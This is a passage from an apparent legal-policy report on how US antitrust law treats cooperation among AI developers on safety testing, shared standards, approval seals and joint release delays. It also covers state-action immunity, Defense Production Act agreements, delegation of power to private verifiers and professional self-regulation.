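### Sharing test methods and incident data

An agreement to share test methods and incident reports carries the least antitrust risk. If OpenAI tells Anthropic how its agents got into Hugging Face, Anthropic can look for the same weakness, and both companies remain free to sell whatever they like. A court would apply the rule of reason and would probably find little harm to competition.

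In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that they may have left out unreleased models for fear of antitrust scrutiny. That would have been a reasonable precaution, because a company that tests a rival's unreleased model learns what the model can do and perhaps when it will go on sale, and can plan its own prices and releases accordingly.

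Developers can reduce antitrust risk by sharing only technical information, or by sending information through a neutral body that removes commercial details. But an intermediary doesn't remove the risk entirely. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a lawsuit accusing Atlantic City casino hotels of fixing room rates through shared pricing software. In July, a federal appeals court allowed the suit to proceed, partly because the hotels allegedly knew that their competitors were also feeding private data into the software. The appeals court that covers California had earlier reached the opposite result in a similar case. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its confidentiality rules protect competition as well as trade secrets.

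Antitrust officials have been watching cooperation among developers since before the current debate. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said his staff discussed AI companies' information-sharing "every single day", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He declined to comment on a reported effort by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to stop Chinese companies from copying their models.

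### A voluntary common standard

A common standard carries more antitrust risk because it affects what companies sell. If the companies that signed the White House Accord jointly write their minimum standards for internal controls, but each remains free to do more, less or something else, a court would most likely apply the rule of reason. Common standards can help customers compare products and spare each developer from inventing its own tests.

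A minimum safety standard can also become a maximum if developers agree not to test for more than it requires. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the leading American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, so that none would have to install better equipment than the others. They settled without admitting that they had broken the law. Enforcing antitrust law against a similar agreement among AI developers would promote safety.

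The other danger is that some companies will manipulate the standard to hurt a competitor. The Court's remark about product standards comes from *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a case about plastic conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring in buildings. The National Fire Protection Association was due to vote at its 1980 meeting on allowing plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 new members, paid for them to attend and told them how to vote, and the proposal lost by four votes.

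The recruits had broken none of the association's rules. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, argued that it was only trying to influence governments, which companies may generally do even for selfish reasons. The Supreme Court disagreed because the vote took place in a private association whose members included companies with money at stake. The Court explained that private safety standards are usually judged under the rule of reason because they can be beneficial when they rest on "the merits of objective expert judgments" and on procedures that prevent interested members from biasing the result.

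An AI standards body could easily have the same problem. Suppose it lets each company send as many voting members as it wants to decide whether a new test for biological risk is good enough. Google could send 200 people and a start-up two. Even if Google's employees were excellent scientists who followed every rule, the result would depend more on Google's size than on the quality of the test.

### A seal that shuts a rival out

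A seal of approval carries even more antitrust risk when a company can't do business without it. The maker of the Radiant Burner, a gas heater for homes, twice submitted it to the American Gas Association's laboratories, and the association refused its seal both times. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), the company claimed that the association had no objective standards and let rival manufacturers influence the decision. The association's members also included gas utilities, which allegedly refused to supply gas to burners without the seal, leaving customers little reason to buy them.

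The Supreme Court held that the agreement not to supply gas, if the company could prove it, was illegal per se. Later decisions narrowed this rule, and since 1985 courts have generally condemned a boycott without further inquiry only if the companies behind it have market power or control something their rivals need to compete.

For AI developers, the closest equivalent to gas is cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power that other companies use to run AI models. All three also develop their own models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If the Forum issued a safety seal and the three agreed to host only models that had it, a start-up denied the seal would be in much the same position as Radiant. If each cloud company decided independently whether to require the seal, there would be no agreed boycott, though the start-up might struggle just as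 badly.

A standards body can also be liable for abuses it knows nothing about. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a boiler safety code that most states had adopted as law. Hydrolevel made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of its main competitor, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted the relevant part of the code. He helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the subcommittee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that they were unsafe. The society sent the reply on its letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to discourage Hydrolevel's customers.

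In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable for its volunteers' antitrust violations, although it was a nonprofit and the volunteers had not acted for its benefit. They had appeared to speak for the society, and customers believed them because of its reputation. The Court reasoned that making the society pay would encourage it to prevent such violations.

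This matters for AI because someone would constantly have to interpret the standard. A committee would have to decide, for example, whether a developer could dismiss a bad result because the test appeared saturated, as Anthropic did with its influence-campaign test. If an Anthropic employee on that committee rejected the same explanation from Cohere, a smaller developer, the standards body might be liable for damages.

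### What the cases mean for an AI standards body

To avoid these problems, the body would need written criteria, based on evidence and fixed before a developer submits its model. Members should not vote on a competitor's model or answer official questions about one. The body should also limit how many votes one company or group of allies can control, and require members to disclose who pays their expenses. A developer that fails should receive reasons and be able to appeal to people who took no part in the first decision. The body should let customers and cloud companies decide for themselves how to treat models without its seal.

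The courts have not set out these steps as a checklist, and a body that followed them all could still lose under the rule of reason. But following them would make it harder to show that the body was a cover for attacking competitors, and would give developers that fail a better reason to accept the result.

The body would have trouble finding experts with no stake in the outcome, since most people who know leading models well work for developers or for evaluators who depend on them for access. It could let developers' employees give evidence but leave the vote to others. This would be slower, and the voters might misunderstand the evidence, but excluding the interested experts entirely would be worse.

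Some sincere safety rules will hurt particular competitors. Suppose a standards body requires a filtering system like the one around Opus 5.5. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, so the rule would exclude every developer of such models. Companies that sell closed models would profit from the rule, but it would also address a real danger. A court would probably ask how the body reached its decision and whether a less restrictive rule, such as requiring developers to remove hazardous material from the training data, would have worked.

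### A joint delay

An agreement to delay releases until models pass their tests carries the most antitrust risk. It directly limits output, so a court might condemn it under the per se rule without considering the tests.

Much depends on the design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers stop work on a model that fails an evaluation, and others then pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and put safeguards in place. Felstead examines its four versions:

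- If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little antitrust risk because nobody has agreed to anything.
- If developers sign a contract to pause together, they risk per se condemnation.
- If each makes a separate contract with the same auditor, they have a better argument for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test still stops another company's work, so the contracts may operate like a joint restriction.
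- If a law requires the pause, obeying it does not violate antitrust law.

Developers want a pause to include firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, because otherwise each would suspect the others of continuing in secret. Felstead points out that these features are also the best evidence of an agreement. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court but less effective at stopping a dangerous model.

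Developers have some grounds to ask for the rule of reason. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule because sports teams must agree on some restrictions to have a product at all. The analogy to AI is loose, because OpenAI can release a model without Google's cooperation. A short delay while several developers fixed a shared flaw would be easier to defend than a general agreement to slow down. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes a collective slowdown from joint investment in safety research that leaves each company to set its own timetable.

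On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini brought a proposed class action in California against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers date much of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when Dario Amodei called for slower development and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed. The subscribers accept that a company may slow down on its own. But they argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This argument is close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

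The subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Praising a rival's essay may not amount to a promise to follow it, and Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, describes the other leaders as endorsing "variations" of Amodei's request. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 four days after the subscribers sued, which does not suggest that it was holding back. The subscribers will also have to show that they were harmed. The Legal 500 reports that a federal judge recently dismissed claims that Google's default search engine agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search options. AI subscribers would need evidence that they would otherwise have received better models sooner.

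The table sets out the four agreements in rising order of risk.

| Agreement | Likely test | Main antitrust danger | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing test methods and incident data | Rule of reason | Companies learn each other's prices, plans or release dates | Share only technical details |
| Voluntary common standard | Rule of reason | Powerful members write it to suit themselves, or agree not to exceed it | Balanced voting and freedom to do more |
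| Seal of approval that shuts a rival out | Rule of reason, or per se if members jointly cut off something essential | Competitors decide who may enter the market | Independent decisions, appeals and no agreed boycott |
| Joint delay until models pass tests | Serious risk of the per se rule | Customers can't turn to a faster rival | Separate decisions, or a legal requirement |

### Existing routes and their gaps

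In 2004, Congress reduced the antitrust risk of setting voluntary standards by extending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to organizations that develop them. Courts must judge these organizations' standards work under the rule of reason, and an organization that notifies the government in time can limit its liability to actual rather than triple damages. To qualify, an organization must have open and balanced procedures, decide by consensus, and offer due process and appeals. These requirements resemble the lessons of the standards cases, and a group limited to leading developers would have trouble meeting them.

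The 2004 law protects the standards body but not the companies that take part in its work. If Anthropic and Google manipulated a standard, they could owe triple damages even if the standards body did not. Companies can get similar protection for a joint research venture, and Felstead thinks many kinds of joint safety testing would qualify. However, the act excludes agreements that restrict what the partners sell, so it probably wouldn't cover a joint pause. Felstead suggests an amendment to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

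Before they act, developers can also describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may say that it does not currently intend to challenge the plan, decline to take a position, or warn that it might sue. A favorable letter would be reassuring, but the department could still challenge the plan later, and states and private customers, like the subscribers who sued in September, could sue without the department's permission.

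Officials and lawyers often cite the *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2014. According to an analysis on Mondaq, it explains that companies are unlikely to have antitrust problems if they share technical signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output or business plans. In 2015, Congress went further and exempted such exchanges from antitrust law when they serve cybersecurity. Developers could rely on these precedents to warn each other about stolen passwords or a method of breaking a model's safeguards, but neither covers an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

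In 2000, the agencies issued broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for low-risk agreements, such as those between companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical newsletter article by aicentral, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. Restoring the old safety zones wouldn't help the leading developers much, because their combined share would probably exceed the limit.

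### The request for a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Holland & Knight explains that his plan also includes agreed checkpoints, where a model with a dangerous ability would have to pass certain tests before further development or release. Developers might also limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver that covered only conversations would therefore not protect the agreements Amodei hoped those conversations would produce. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

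Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, speaking for himself on 15 September, said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers against new competitors, The Indian Express reports. He has also said that this combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere has an obvious interest in keeping its larger rivals from setting its rules, but what the steel companies did in *Allied Tube* makes his worry reasonable.

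The fear of shutting out competitors applies more to licenses and seals than to a slowdown. If only the leading developers slow down, Cohere has more time to catch up. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious developers catch up. But the leaders would then want other developers to follow the same rules, and those rules could well become the barrier Ferguson fears.

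Other officials thought developers could cooperate without an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who was leading the Antitrust Division, said on 17 September that the government was considering updating the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI. He offered to meet any leading developer with a concern, but none had yet asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, and that companies don't need to coordinate to make their products safe. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said that existing laws already cover "dangerous, unvetted or defective products".

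Some of this disagreement arises because people mean different things by "cooperation." Kanter is right about sharing a security flaw. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, also said his company did not need a waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Amodei is right that a joint limit on development is much riskier. The laws Khan cites could punish a company after it released a dangerous product, but they would not reassure one developer that its rivals had also stopped training.

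The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a politically varied panel of antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One wanted the agencies to answer requests for business review letters promptly, and warned that industries have a long history of using safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition, and doubted that they had the expertise to do so. A third preferred regulation before release, because developers had shown that their own incentives were not enough. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination.

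Guidance seems the better choice for shared tests and incident reports, where developers mainly need reassurance about conduct that is probably already legal. It could also describe the procedures a standards body should follow. But an agency can't legalize a joint delay by promising not to sue. Congress would have to pass a law allowing it, or a government would have to require or approve the delay under the separate rules on immunity.

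On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) issued guidance on how prosecutors will evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the administration calls "super intelligence". *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that prosecutors may give a company credit for a sensible program even if it fails to prevent misconduct, and that the nine-page memo creates no new legal obligations. The article does not mention cooperation between competitors. The task force behind the guidance could address that later, since it includes representatives of the Antitrust Division, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*. The guidance helps a developer prepare for questions about its own controls, but offers little help on whether it may agree on a release test with a competitor such as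 Google.

### A lawful standard can still be unsafe

Antitrust courts ask whether an agreement harms competition, so they can find a standard lawful without deciding whether it makes anyone safer. Suppose an open, balanced body adopted a biology test that catches only 40 percent of unsafe models. The standard would probably be lawful if every developer could apply, no competitor controlled the result and customers remained free to buy models that failed. But in the earlier worked example, a model that passed such a test still had a 6.6 percent chance of being unsafe.

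A court could also rule against a standards body that had correctly rejected a dangerous model, if the developer's rivals had packed the vote and kept the model off the market, and the developer might then collect damages. Someone who caught a disease made with the help of a model that had passed a weak test would probably have no antitrust claim, because a loss of competition would not have caused the illness.

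## Government approval as a shield from antitrust law

If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI privately agreed to keep certain models off the market, their customers could sue them, whereas if a state ordered the same restriction, the companies would be obeying the law. Cases are harder when a state lets private parties restrict competition and leaves the details to them. Federal courts decide these cases under a doctrine called state-action immunity, which exempts some conduct from federal antitrust law. The doctrine began with a case about raisins, and its leading modern case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015), which concerned teeth whitening.

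### Raisins and wine

California once ran a program to support farm prices. Ten or more growers of a crop could petition a state commission for a marketing plan. The commission picked a committee from the growers' nominees to draft the plan, and could then modify or approve the draft. The plan took effect only if 65 percent of the growers, with at least 51 percent of the acreage, agreed. One grower sued over the raisin plan, which controlled the quality and quantity of raisins sold, the timing of sales and the price.

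In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld California's raisin marketing plan because it saw no sign that Congress had meant the Sherman Act to stop states from regulating. The Court assumed that the plan would have violated the act if the growers had organized it themselves. Most California raisins went to buyers outside the state, so this immunity can protect a restriction whose costs fall largely on people who can't vote there. But the Court warned that a state can't give private parties immunity just by authorizing them to break the law.

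The Court turned that warning into a two-part test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). California required wine producers to set the prices at which wholesalers resold their wine, and state officials charged Midcal, a wholesaler, with selling 27 cases below those prices. The Court held that such a restriction is immune from antitrust law only if the state has clearly articulated it as policy and actively supervises it. California passed the first part because its legislature plainly wanted fixed wine prices. It failed the second because it provided only what the Court called a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price-fixing. Officials enforced whatever prices the producers chose, without setting them, checking that they were reasonable or monitoring the market.

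The first part requires a state to have given private parties a power that ordinarily reduces competition. That alone isn't enough, because a legislature can approve a broad policy and leave the important choices to the companies. If a state let AI developers jointly set "biological safety standards", its legislators would have approved the idea of standards but might never have considered a particular standard that only the three largest developers could meet. Active supervision requires a public official to consider that particular standard.

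### The dentists and the teeth whiteners

North Carolina's dental board was a state agency with eight members. The state's dentists elected six practicing dentists, hygienists elected one hygienist, and the governor appointed one member to represent consumers. The dental law gave public officials no way to remove an elected member.

Dentists in the state began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and most of the board's members in the years at issue earned substantial fees from whitening. By 2003, people who were not dentists were offering the service for less. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board opened an investigation led by a dentist and excluded its hygienist and consumer member from it. The board's chief operations officer said that it was "going forth to do battle".

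Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters on its official letterhead to teeth whiteners and makers of whitening products. In many of them, it ordered the recipient to stop practicing dentistry and warned that practicing without a license was a crime, although the dental law did not mention whitening. The board also persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its licensees, and suggested that shopping malls consider expelling whitening kiosks. After these actions, the competitors left the market.

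The board could instead have let people who didn't earn money from whitening teeth decide, by asking a court to stop the whiteners or by writing a formal rule and sending it to an independent state commission for approval.

The FTC brought a case against the board in 2010. The board argued that it was protecting the public, but the FTC rejected this, citing considerable evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe, and ordered the board to stop sending the letters. The board claimed immunity as a state agency.

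The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the board, six to three. It held that a board needs active state supervision if a controlling number of its decision-makers are active participants in the market it regulates, even if the state calls it an agency. The board did not claim to have had such supervision. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, was concerned that people who regulate their own market can confuse their interests with the public's without noticing, though he did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

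Kennedy was also strict because, under an earlier decision, courts don't investigate a body's motives to take away its immunity once it has qualified. They therefore have to examine its structure before granting immunity. Cities need only a clearly articulated state policy to qualify, because they answer to voters, regulate many fields and have little reason to fix prices for private gain.

North Carolina also argued that the threat of lawsuits would discourage dentists from public service. Kennedy replied that a state can protect them by supervising their decisions, and that anyone who thinks antitrust law is bad for a profession should complain to the legislature. Developers who say antitrust law keeps their experts off safety bodies would probably get the same answer.

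In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the board was a state agency and that this should have ended the case. States had staffed medical and dental boards with practitioners since before the Sherman Act, because practitioners know the work. A board of accountants, for example, would be less likely to favor dentists but would know much less about dentistry. Alito asked what counts as a "controlling number" of active market participants, and whether a dentist who stops practicing during a short term on the board is still one. He also noted that an industry can capture a regulator without holding any seats on it.

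Alito's best evidence was *Parker* itself, in which growers proposed the raisin plan, nominated its drafters and had to approve it by vote. However, the commission in *Parker* could modify the plan before it took effect, whereas no state official outside the dental board appears to have approved its letters. Alito's questions about which boards the rule covers are harder to answer. On a state AI safety board, for example, it is unclear whether an engineer who takes a year's leave from Google to serve and then returns would count as an active participant.

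### What active supervision requires

Officials don't have to run the private body from day to day, and much depends on the circumstances. But the U.S. Supreme Court listed four constant requirements:

- **The supervisor must review the substance of the decision.** Checking that the private body followed its procedures is not enough. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), a surgeon accused competing doctors of using a hospital's peer review to drive him out. Oregon's health officials could check that the hospital had a review procedure, but not whether its decision was justified.
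- **The supervisor must have the power to veto or modify particular decisions.** An official who can only comment doesn't qualify.
- **The supervisor must actually decide.** In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), insurers jointly set fees that took effect unless the state objected. Officials had checked some filings only for arithmetic and others not at all, so their silence did not count as approval.
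- **The supervisor must not be an active participant in the market.** Google could not supervise a rule that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote.

### A hypothetical verifier in California

Suppose California designates a private firm called Assay as an independent verification organization (IVO) under SB 813. Assay adopts a biological safety standard that engineers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI helped shape. The standard requires models to run behind a filter that users can't remove, so a start-up that publishes open-weight models can't meet it. Insurers then refuse to cover the start-up's customers, and the start-up sues Assay and the three developers.

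The court would first ask who chose the standard. If the Government Operations Agency had written it, the defendants would have a better claim to immunity, because the agency does not sell AI models. They might have had a similar claim if the standard had come from the state commission that legislators dropped from SB 813. But Assay is a private firm that chose its own standard, so it must pass both parts of the *Midcal* test.

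It would probably fail the first part. Audits under SB 813 are voluntary and, according to the enacted text on GovBuddy, nobody is liable merely for failing to follow a standard. The agency must also state prominently that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system or model. Since developers are free to ignore the verifiers, the legislature is very unlikely to have intended the verifiers to keep a developer out of the market.

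Assay's lawyers could reply that the legislature must have expected common standards, because it required engineers from competing companies to join the agency's working groups, and that the state's refusal to endorse applied to particular models, not to standards. Both points are true, but neither shows that the legislature expected a standard to exclude a competitor. By contrast, the law in *Parker* plainly let growers limit sales.

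The second part of the test is also difficult for Assay, even though the agency would be a suitable supervisor.

| What active supervision requires | What SB 813 provides | Does Assay's standard qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of substance | The agency sees an IVO's methods when it applies and a summary every year | Only if officials examine the filter rule itself, which the law does not require |
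| Power to veto or modify | The agency will write procedures to suspend an IVO or end its designation | Doubtful: the agency could remove Assay but has no express power to change its standard |
| Actual decision | No requirement to approve each standard | No, if the agency stays silent |
| Supervisor outside the market | A state agency decides, and developers' engineers advise | Yes |

Assay and the developers would therefore probably have no immunity, though no court has ruled on the question. If the agency approved each standard separately, that would help with supervision, but the agency could not supply a policy that the legislature never adopted.

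Without immunity, the defendants could still win under the rule of reason, or because the developers had done no more than give Assay advice.

BSA, a trade group for software companies, objected that SB 813 could favor particular methods too early and create an expectation that developers need a state-designated IVO. If BSA is right, an audit could become necessary in practice while remaining voluntary in law. The start-up would be excluded much as it would be under a compulsory rule, but those responsible would find it harder to claim that the state had chosen to exclude it.

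### Encouragement from Washington

State-action immunity rests on respect for the states as sovereign governments. A federal official can't use it to exempt AI developers from federal antitrust law, even if the official approves of their agreement.

The Supreme Court considered such encouragement in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). In the mid-1930s, large oil companies bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep it from pushing prices down. Federal officials had supported similar efforts under an emergency recovery law, and the companies argued that the government had known about their program and acquiesced. The Court held that they would have no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the program or tacitly approved it. Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity, and the companies had not followed it.

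President Trump's signature on the White House Accord therefore doesn't give the companies antitrust immunity. If they used the Accord as an occasion to agree on a joint delay, his approval might make the Justice Department less likely to sue, but state attorneys general and customers could still sue.

Congress can expressly exempt conduct from antitrust law. In rare cases, courts also find an implied exemption because Congress set up a system of regulation that can't work alongside antitrust law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. Federal law required the exchange to regulate its members, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no power to review this decision. The Supreme Court upheld the dealer's antitrust claim.

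The Court was more generous in *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), a case about how banks sold newly issued shares. It found implied immunity because the SEC had authority over the conduct, used it, and might give instructions that conflicted with antitrust rulings. The conduct was also central to what securities law regulates.

AI developers could not easily make the same argument today. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement and does not supervise arrangements between developers. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have authority over verifiers, and developers might have a stronger case. But a court would still ask whether the department had authority over the particular agreement and had used it.

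### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, offers companies antitrust protection under government supervision. The government can sponsor "voluntary agreements" between companies when conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense, which includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Officials attend the negotiations and keep records of them. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the FTC, must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow an approved agreement then have a defense against antitrust claims, unless the plaintiff shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law. In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the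 COVID-19 pandemic.

The procedure comes close to meeting all four requirements of active supervision, because officials outside the market review the agreement's substance and must approve it. It could suit a plan to share information about an AI system that was attacking power stations. A joint delay would be harder to fit under the act, which exists mainly to help the country produce what it needs. A court might doubt that an agreement to release fewer models serves that purpose.

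Section 708 of the Defense Production Act has no expiry date, but most of the act, including its definition of national defense, lapses unless Congress renews it. Before relying on the act, developers would have to confirm that the authority they needed was in force.

### Joint lobbying

Competitors can ask for a law together without immunity of this kind. The railroads in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) had run a misleading publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act does not prohibit such attempts to influence the government, even when a company's motive is to damage its competitors. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI may therefore jointly ask Congress for a licensing law that would be expensive for Cohere.

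The protection doesn't cover a sham, such as filing a series of baseless objections to a competitor's license just to delay it. It also doesn't let companies agree among themselves to follow a proposed rule while they wait for Congress to vote on it.

The same distinction applies to California's working groups. The engineers would probably be protected when they advised the agency to require a filter, because that is petitioning the government. If their employers then agreed among themselves to refuse cloud services to any model without the filter, the earlier advice would not protect that agreement. Lobbying a private standards body doesn't receive the same protection either, as the makers of electrical conduit learned in *Allied Tube*.

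### How much power a private body may hold

If a government gives a private verifier more authority, it may face a constitutional objection, because Congress can't hand public power to a private body without keeping control of it. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers, with the agreement of most miners, set working hours for the whole industry. The Court objected particularly to giving companies power over their own competitors.

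Under the current rule, a private body may "aid" a public body that retains authority over how federal law is carried out, but it may not create the law itself (federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, quoted in Jenner & Block's *Racing on the Emergency Docket*). Courts disagree about how much control the public body must keep, and the main dispute concerns horse racing.

In 2020, Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Fifth Circuit appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC had too little control over the rules. Congress then let the FTC repeal, add to and modify them. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), all three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have accepted it.

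The appeals courts still disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches and impose fines. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits thought that the FTC could control these activities well enough by changing the rules. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, because the FTC reviews a penalty only after the Authority has acted. In a 2025 case on telephone subsidies, the Supreme Court accepted a private administrator that remained subordinate to a federal agency. It then told the Fifth and Sixth Circuits to reconsider their rulings in light of that decision. The Sixth Circuit reaffirmed its view in December 2025. On 11 June 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026) reissued its earlier ruling, concluding that the subsidy case did not affect it.

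The docket for the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 25-1325* (2026) shows that by then the losing side in the Sixth Circuit case had petitioned the Court to hear it, filing on 15 May. In July, the Authority was also preparing to appeal the Fifth Circuit's decision, which that court had put on hold. FBT Gibbons reported that the law remained in effect in most places but was not being enforced in Louisiana and West Virginia.

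The Authority had compared itself with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices American stockbrokers under SEC oversight. The Fifth Circuit rejected the comparison because the SEC can enforce FINRA's rules itself, remove its directors and withdraw its registration, while the FTC has no such powers over the horse racing body. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that even FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion could have destroyed the firm before any public official considered its case. The Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute in June 2025.

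SB 813 creates little difficulty of this kind because its audits are voluntary. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use an IVO, but the bill as introduced appears to let the Commerce Department decide whether to act on the IVO's findings. If Congress instead let a private verifier suspend a model for three months before any government official reviewed the case, the developer would have an objection much like Alpine's.

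### Is active supervision a good test of legitimacy?

The antitrust test also has merit outside antitrust law. A decision passes if someone with no stake in the market examined it and had the power to change it, so nobody has to prove that the developer acted in bad faith, which outsiders can rarely do. Anthropic's decision to narrow its CB-2 threshold would fail the test even if the new threshold were better.

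The test also makes clear who is responsible for a restriction. The U.S. Supreme Court wants states to accept political accountability for the restrictions they permit, so that voters who dislike one know whom to blame. An official who has signed off on a safety threshold can't later claim that the company alone was responsible for it.

However, a supervisor who stays out of the market can still have an interest in the result. An official may hope for a job at OpenAI, or want a model released quickly because the military needs it. Neither official would be an active market participant, as the dentists were. Alito identified this weakness when he called the majority's test for capture crude. A supervised decision can also be unfair. California's raisin plan had immunity even though it was meant to benefit growers and people who bought raisins paid for it.

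The test has even less to do with accuracy. Kennedy wrote that the question was whether the conduct was really the state's, not whether it was efficient, well functioning or wise. A court can reasonably use that test to decide whether federal antitrust law should give way to state policy, but passing it is far too little reason to believe that a model can't help make a new pathogen.

A state could meet all four requirements while supervising a biology test that misses most unsafe models. An official with full power to reject the test but no knowledge of biology could read it carefully and approve it in good faith.

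## Professional self-regulation and whether AI development fits it

Most people with the expertise to supervise AI safety tests work for developers or depend on them for access. Medicine, law and engineering have long had a similar problem. They usually let qualified members judge one another, under conditions meant to protect everyone else.

### The professional bargain

A family whose relative dies after surgery usually can't tell whether the surgeon was careless or the disease was incurable. States therefore let doctors decide much of what counts as good medicine, and forbid unqualified people to practice it. In return, doctors must qualify before they start, accept duties that each owes personally, and answer to a disciplinary body that can take away their license.

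A professional's personal duty still applies when an employer gives contrary instructions. In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* (2021), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe describes the ethics code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, which requires engineers to hold public safety "paramount". An engineer who is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. In 2015, the society's ethics board decided that a computer engineer could not write software that would understate pollution from power generators.

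Professions also use their powers for their own benefit. They can keep fees high by making entry difficult, and members may be lenient with colleagues who could one day judge them.

### How antitrust law treats professional rules

In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument that antitrust law did not apply to professions because they were not trades. The Goldfarbs were buying a house and needed a lawyer to examine the title. The first one they asked quoted 1 percent of the property's value, the minimum in the local bar association's fee schedule. They wrote to 36 others, and none of the 19 who replied offered a lower price. The state bar, which every practicing lawyer had to join, had warned that lawyers who habitually undercut such a schedule would be presumed guilty of misconduct.

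The Court found price-fixing. It rejected the claim that lawyers' aim of serving the community made them exempt, because they also sell a service for money. But in footnote 17, it said that the public-service side of a profession might require courts to treat some practices differently from the same practices in an ordinary business, though it did not say which ones. Three years later, in *Professional Engineers*, it refused to excuse the engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

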